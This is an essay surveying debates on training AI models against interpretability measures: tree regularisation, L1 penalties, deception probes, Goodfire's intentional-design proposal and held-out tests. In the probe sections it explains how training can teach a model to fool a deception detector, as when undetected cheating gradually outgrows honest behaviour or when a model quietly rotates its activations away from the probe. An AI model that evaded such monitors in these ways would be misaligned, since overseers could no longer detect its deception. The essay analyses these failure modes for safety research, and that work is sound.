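People take longer to classify an animal with a deep decision tree than with a shallow one, so path length is a fair measure of how hard a tree is to follow. But the trees in the experiment that showed this were not trained to have a low path-length penalty. Once a model is trained to lower a measure, the measure may no longer reflect how easy the model is to understand, because the easiest way to lower it may not make the model any clearer.

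When training on a measure of interpretability spoils the measure, it is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a 1975 paper on monetary relationships by Charles Goodhart. For example, training can lower an L1 penalty by rescaling a unit's weights without changing what the network computes, and a planner that maximises legibility without a limit moves the robot's hand across the room.

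### Simple only on the reference data

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict which patients will need a ventilator, and penalises the average path length (APL) of a decision tree that imitates the network. To save time, it fits the tree to a fixed set of reference patients. None of them happens to be over 80, although a tenth of the hospital's patients are. Training could produce any of three networks.

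| Network | Task loss | APL on the reference patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complex for everyone | 0.30 | 6 |
| Simple for everyone | 0.34 | 1 |
| Simple up to age 80, complex above | 0.31 | 1 |

The last network beats the first once the penalty strength λ exceeds 0.002. At any λ, it also beats the network that is simple for everyone, because their penalties are equal and its loss is lower. So strengthening the penalty can't solve the problem.

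A fidelity check could miss it too. If the tree matches the last network on every patient up to 80 but on only 60% of the older ones, its overall fidelity is still 96%, higher than Wu and colleagues reported for any outcome in 2018. For networks trained without the penalty, simplicity on the reference patients might have been good evidence of simplicity on other patients, since nothing in training rewarded a difference between the two groups.

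*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a similar gap. One of its experiments penalised a network when the gradients of its predictions did not line up with the gradients of the relevant concepts, but enforcing this locally did not guarantee interpretability globally. A separate comparison tested networks against a rule about the ordering of their outputs. The network with the rule built in broke it least often, while an unconstrained network had the lowest average error but broke the rule most often.

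*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data that produced them, and recommends stress-testing them on data from outside that range. The hospital would find its problem by measuring fidelity on patients over 80. It could also add these patients to the reference set, but the same problem might then arise with another group the set omits.

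### Guessing the wrong concepts

John Wentworth thinks the problem starts before training, when the designer chooses what to penalise. In his dialogue *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?*, a character proposes building networks shaped like decision trees, or mixtures of them. Wentworth replies that researchers have already tried this with random forests, which combine many trees. These forests perform unimpressively by today's standards, and he considers them hard to interpret in much the same way as neural networks.

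Wentworth's explanation is that the real world divides up in a particular way, and so does a network trained on it. A designer who rewards tree-like or sparse networks is guessing at the division instead of discovering it. He compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or any existing map, and then trying to fix it with tweaks.

Another character suggests an L1 penalty on activations, with several refinements. Wentworth agrees that the world has a lot of sparsity, but argues that this doesn't show that L1 gives the right kind, or that this architecture's activations are the right things to make sparse. He also doubts that trial and error will fill in the details, because if the concepts are wrong, "things will just look like a mess", and the designer learns little except that the guess failed.

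This is a different objection from Goodhart's law. It would apply even if training never exploited a gap in the measure.

A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers replied that crude guesses have worked better than Wentworth's argument implies. If a designer had to get nearly everything right before making any progress, sparse autoencoders should find only random sparse garbage. Instead, their features seem closer to meaningful concepts than individual units do, and making the connections sparse as well led to simpler circuits. This is a good answer to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim, but weaker support for the hope that adding more constraints will keep bringing researchers closer to the right concepts.

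Another commenter argued that deep learning works because training is free to form whatever internal concepts suit the data. A light penalty leaves the network about as messy as before, and a heavy one badly damages its performance. But a penalty that captured something true about how the world divides up would guide training usefully, and could make the network both more readable and more capable. If so, a large loss of accuracy is a sign that the penalty is based on a bad guess about those divisions. By that standard, small trees are a poor guess for speech, where tree regularisation reduced accuracy too much before the trees became readable.

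A third commenter had spent months designing a DNA language model to be readable by changing its activation function, without adding a penalty. Many of its units corresponded neatly to biological patterns, but for two patterns of 22 base pairs each, the commenter had hoped for one unit per pattern and instead found groups of units that each responded to a single position. The most helpful tool was a chart of how similar the activations were, which requires few assumptions about what the concepts look like. The commenter counts this as support for Wentworth. But the commenter wanted a practical tool for biologists and got one, so designing for readability was useful before anyone knew the right concepts.

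### Penalising a detector of thoughts

A designer can also penalise particular thoughts, such as an intention to deceive. The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a concept is present.

Steven Byrnes quotes two well-known arguments against training on interpretability measures in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule against what he calls "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Developers rely on that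 technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he argues that training on it would take away this ability where they need it most.

Byrnes agrees with both of them about language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to catch every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same obvious flaw. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some system in the brain must read beliefs and use them to set rewards.

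In Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but does not directly change the beliefs that the system reads. A language model has no such division, so a penalty on a probe's output can change the activations that the probe reads.

In a later correction, Byrnes pointed out that if a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm arises by chance, the reward will make it more common. The reward may also favour partly evasive plans, and so lead step by step to one that doesn't trigger the alarm. Separating beliefs from desires therefore slows the problem without removing it. One commenter suggested applying a detector's updates only to the weights responsible for a model's desires, but it is not clear that language models have such weights.

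### How quickly does a detector fail?

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that some ways of training on a probe spoil it much faster than others. If the probe's output is part of the loss and gradients flow through the probe, the easiest way to lower the loss is to rotate the activations slightly, so that the probe stops responding while the behaviour continues.

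In reinforcement learning, the probe can instead help determine the reward for each complete attempt at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 attempts, and the probe catches 95% of the cheating with no false alarms. Of the 525 attempts that pass the probe, 500 are honest and 25 are undetected cheating, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

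This advantage may not last. If undetected cheating earns 10% more reward than honest work, and each round of training multiplies the two behaviours in proportion to their rewards, the 25 will overtake the 500 after 32 rounds. In *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, Knight Lee similarly argues that repeated rounds of catching bad behaviour and then training for capability would eventually produce, by a kind of natural selection, behaviour that escapes every tool. Lee would allow developers to train on interpretability once, at the end, provided they run their evaluations on the version from before that training and make it as widely available as the new one.

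In a comment, the post's author ranks four arrangements from worst to best: letting gradients flow through the probe, using the probe's output as a reward, using it as a reward but running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and separating beliefs from desires as Byrnes describes. The ranking is plausible, but the post cites experiments for only the middle two.

### Goodfire's case for intentional design

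The interpretability company Goodfire wants to use its tools to shape training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Thomas McGrath observes that a single training example teaches many things. A text that solves maths problems in pirate speak teaches a model both maths and pirate speak. A sparse autoencoder can estimate which features training on that text would strengthen, and a developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate speak.

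McGrath accepts that the simple ways of doing this fail. If a developer removes the pirate direction from the gradient, training still rewards pirate speak, and the model learns to represent it another way. He also concedes that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. His principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients), so an intervention should not oppose what the model is learning from the data. Goodfire reports that models have not yet learned to get round some of its methods, but the essay doesn't explain the algorithms for choosing among features.

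Commenters on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* were unconvinced. One compared the approach to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another argued that choosing which parts of an update to apply is safe only if the developer knows and correctly interprets every part, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts nobody understands.

Other critics want developers to keep interpretability as a held-out test, so that its results remain independent evidence about a finished model. McGrath suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. The training tools need to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He admits that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so both sets could fail together if training changed a model so that the assumption stopped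 holding. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, although McGrath says that these ideas would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

### Are penalties on structure safer?

Sparsity and tree size describe the form of a computation, not its content. Training creates an incentive to evade penalties on either form or content, because complexity can lower the task loss just as cheating can raise a reward. But the consequences differ for someone reading the model.

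A probe that has stopped working gives the same reading as a working probe on a model with nothing to detect, so developers may not notice the failure. Failures of structural penalties are often easier to see. A weight of exactly zero carries no signal, whatever made it zero. If training lowers an L1 penalty by rescaling, the network is still visibly dense. An L1 penalty also creates no particular pressure to conceal deception, because it penalises a weight equally whether the weight supports a deceptive computation or a harmless one.

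Tree regularisation is closer to the case that worries Mowshowitz. Doctors read the same kind of tree that training has shortened, so a strict reading of his rule would forbid the method. Training can spoil the measure without the network intending to hide anything, as the hospital example shows. A short average path can also hide complicated behaviour in rare cases, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to check. The rule seems too broad for L1 penalties, but it is a good reason to distrust a short tree until someone has tested it on patients outside the reference data.

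### Tests that training did not penalise

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The explanation of the bracket circuit in a weight-sparse transformer passed such a test when it predicted a mistake the model makes on long lists. Few experiments compare a penalised measure with a separate one, but two from 2026 come close.

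*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports Goodfire's own experiment, which trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, to correct its false statements. Probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations.

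A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the claims using web search and found 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 came from the corrections, and 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the text more careful. The untrained model had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same flagging and insertion, so much of the gain did not depend on training against the probes.

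More relevantly, the reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 attempts, about as many corrections succeeded when they ran the probes on the trained model's own activations as when they ran them on the original model's. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run of 360 training steps, and they say that further optimisation could change the result. The outside check is also not fully independent, because Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes. If Gemini systematically misjudges some kind of claim, the probes probably learned the same mistake.

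Madsen and colleagues tested structure more directly. Three of their four measures of interpretability match terms in the training loss, such as how accurately the model detects labelled concepts. No loss term targets the fourth, an AI judge's score from 1 to 5 for how well the words that a concept makes most likely match its human-readable label. All four measures improved as the models used more computing power, so the three targeted in training did not improve at the expense of the fourth.

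The fourth measure is still closely related to what training rewards. A concept such as "medicine" should be active in passages about medicine, and predicting the next word in those passages favours medical words. A good score therefore comes partly from the other losses. Testing whether people can use the concepts to predict what the model does would give stronger evidence.

The penalised measures also have gaps. One checks that labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information, but it detects only linear dependence. Suppose a labelled concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an unlabelled one is always its square. The measure would be zero even though the first concept completely determines the second. (Linear independence is enough for dividing up a prediction, which is what the measure is for, but not for showing that the concepts are unrelated.)

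Madsen and colleagues also describe concept leakage, where training the model to predict text makes a concept's activation carry information beyond its label. They counter this by sometimes replacing the model's concept activations with the correct labels during training. None of the four measures tests for leakage directly, and leakage could improve the score for how much of each prediction passes through the concepts.

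Repeated use can spoil a test even when it is kept out of the loss. A commenter on the March 2026 post considers a company that trains models until one passes its interpretability test. Suppose each new model has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being misaligned and caught, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and missed. The model that finally passes is misaligned with probability 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 14%, even though no gradient came from the test. Training on interpretability would be the better choice only if it produced undetected misalignment less often than that. Another commenter argues that every test eventually loses its value as a held-out check, and that developers should then train on it.
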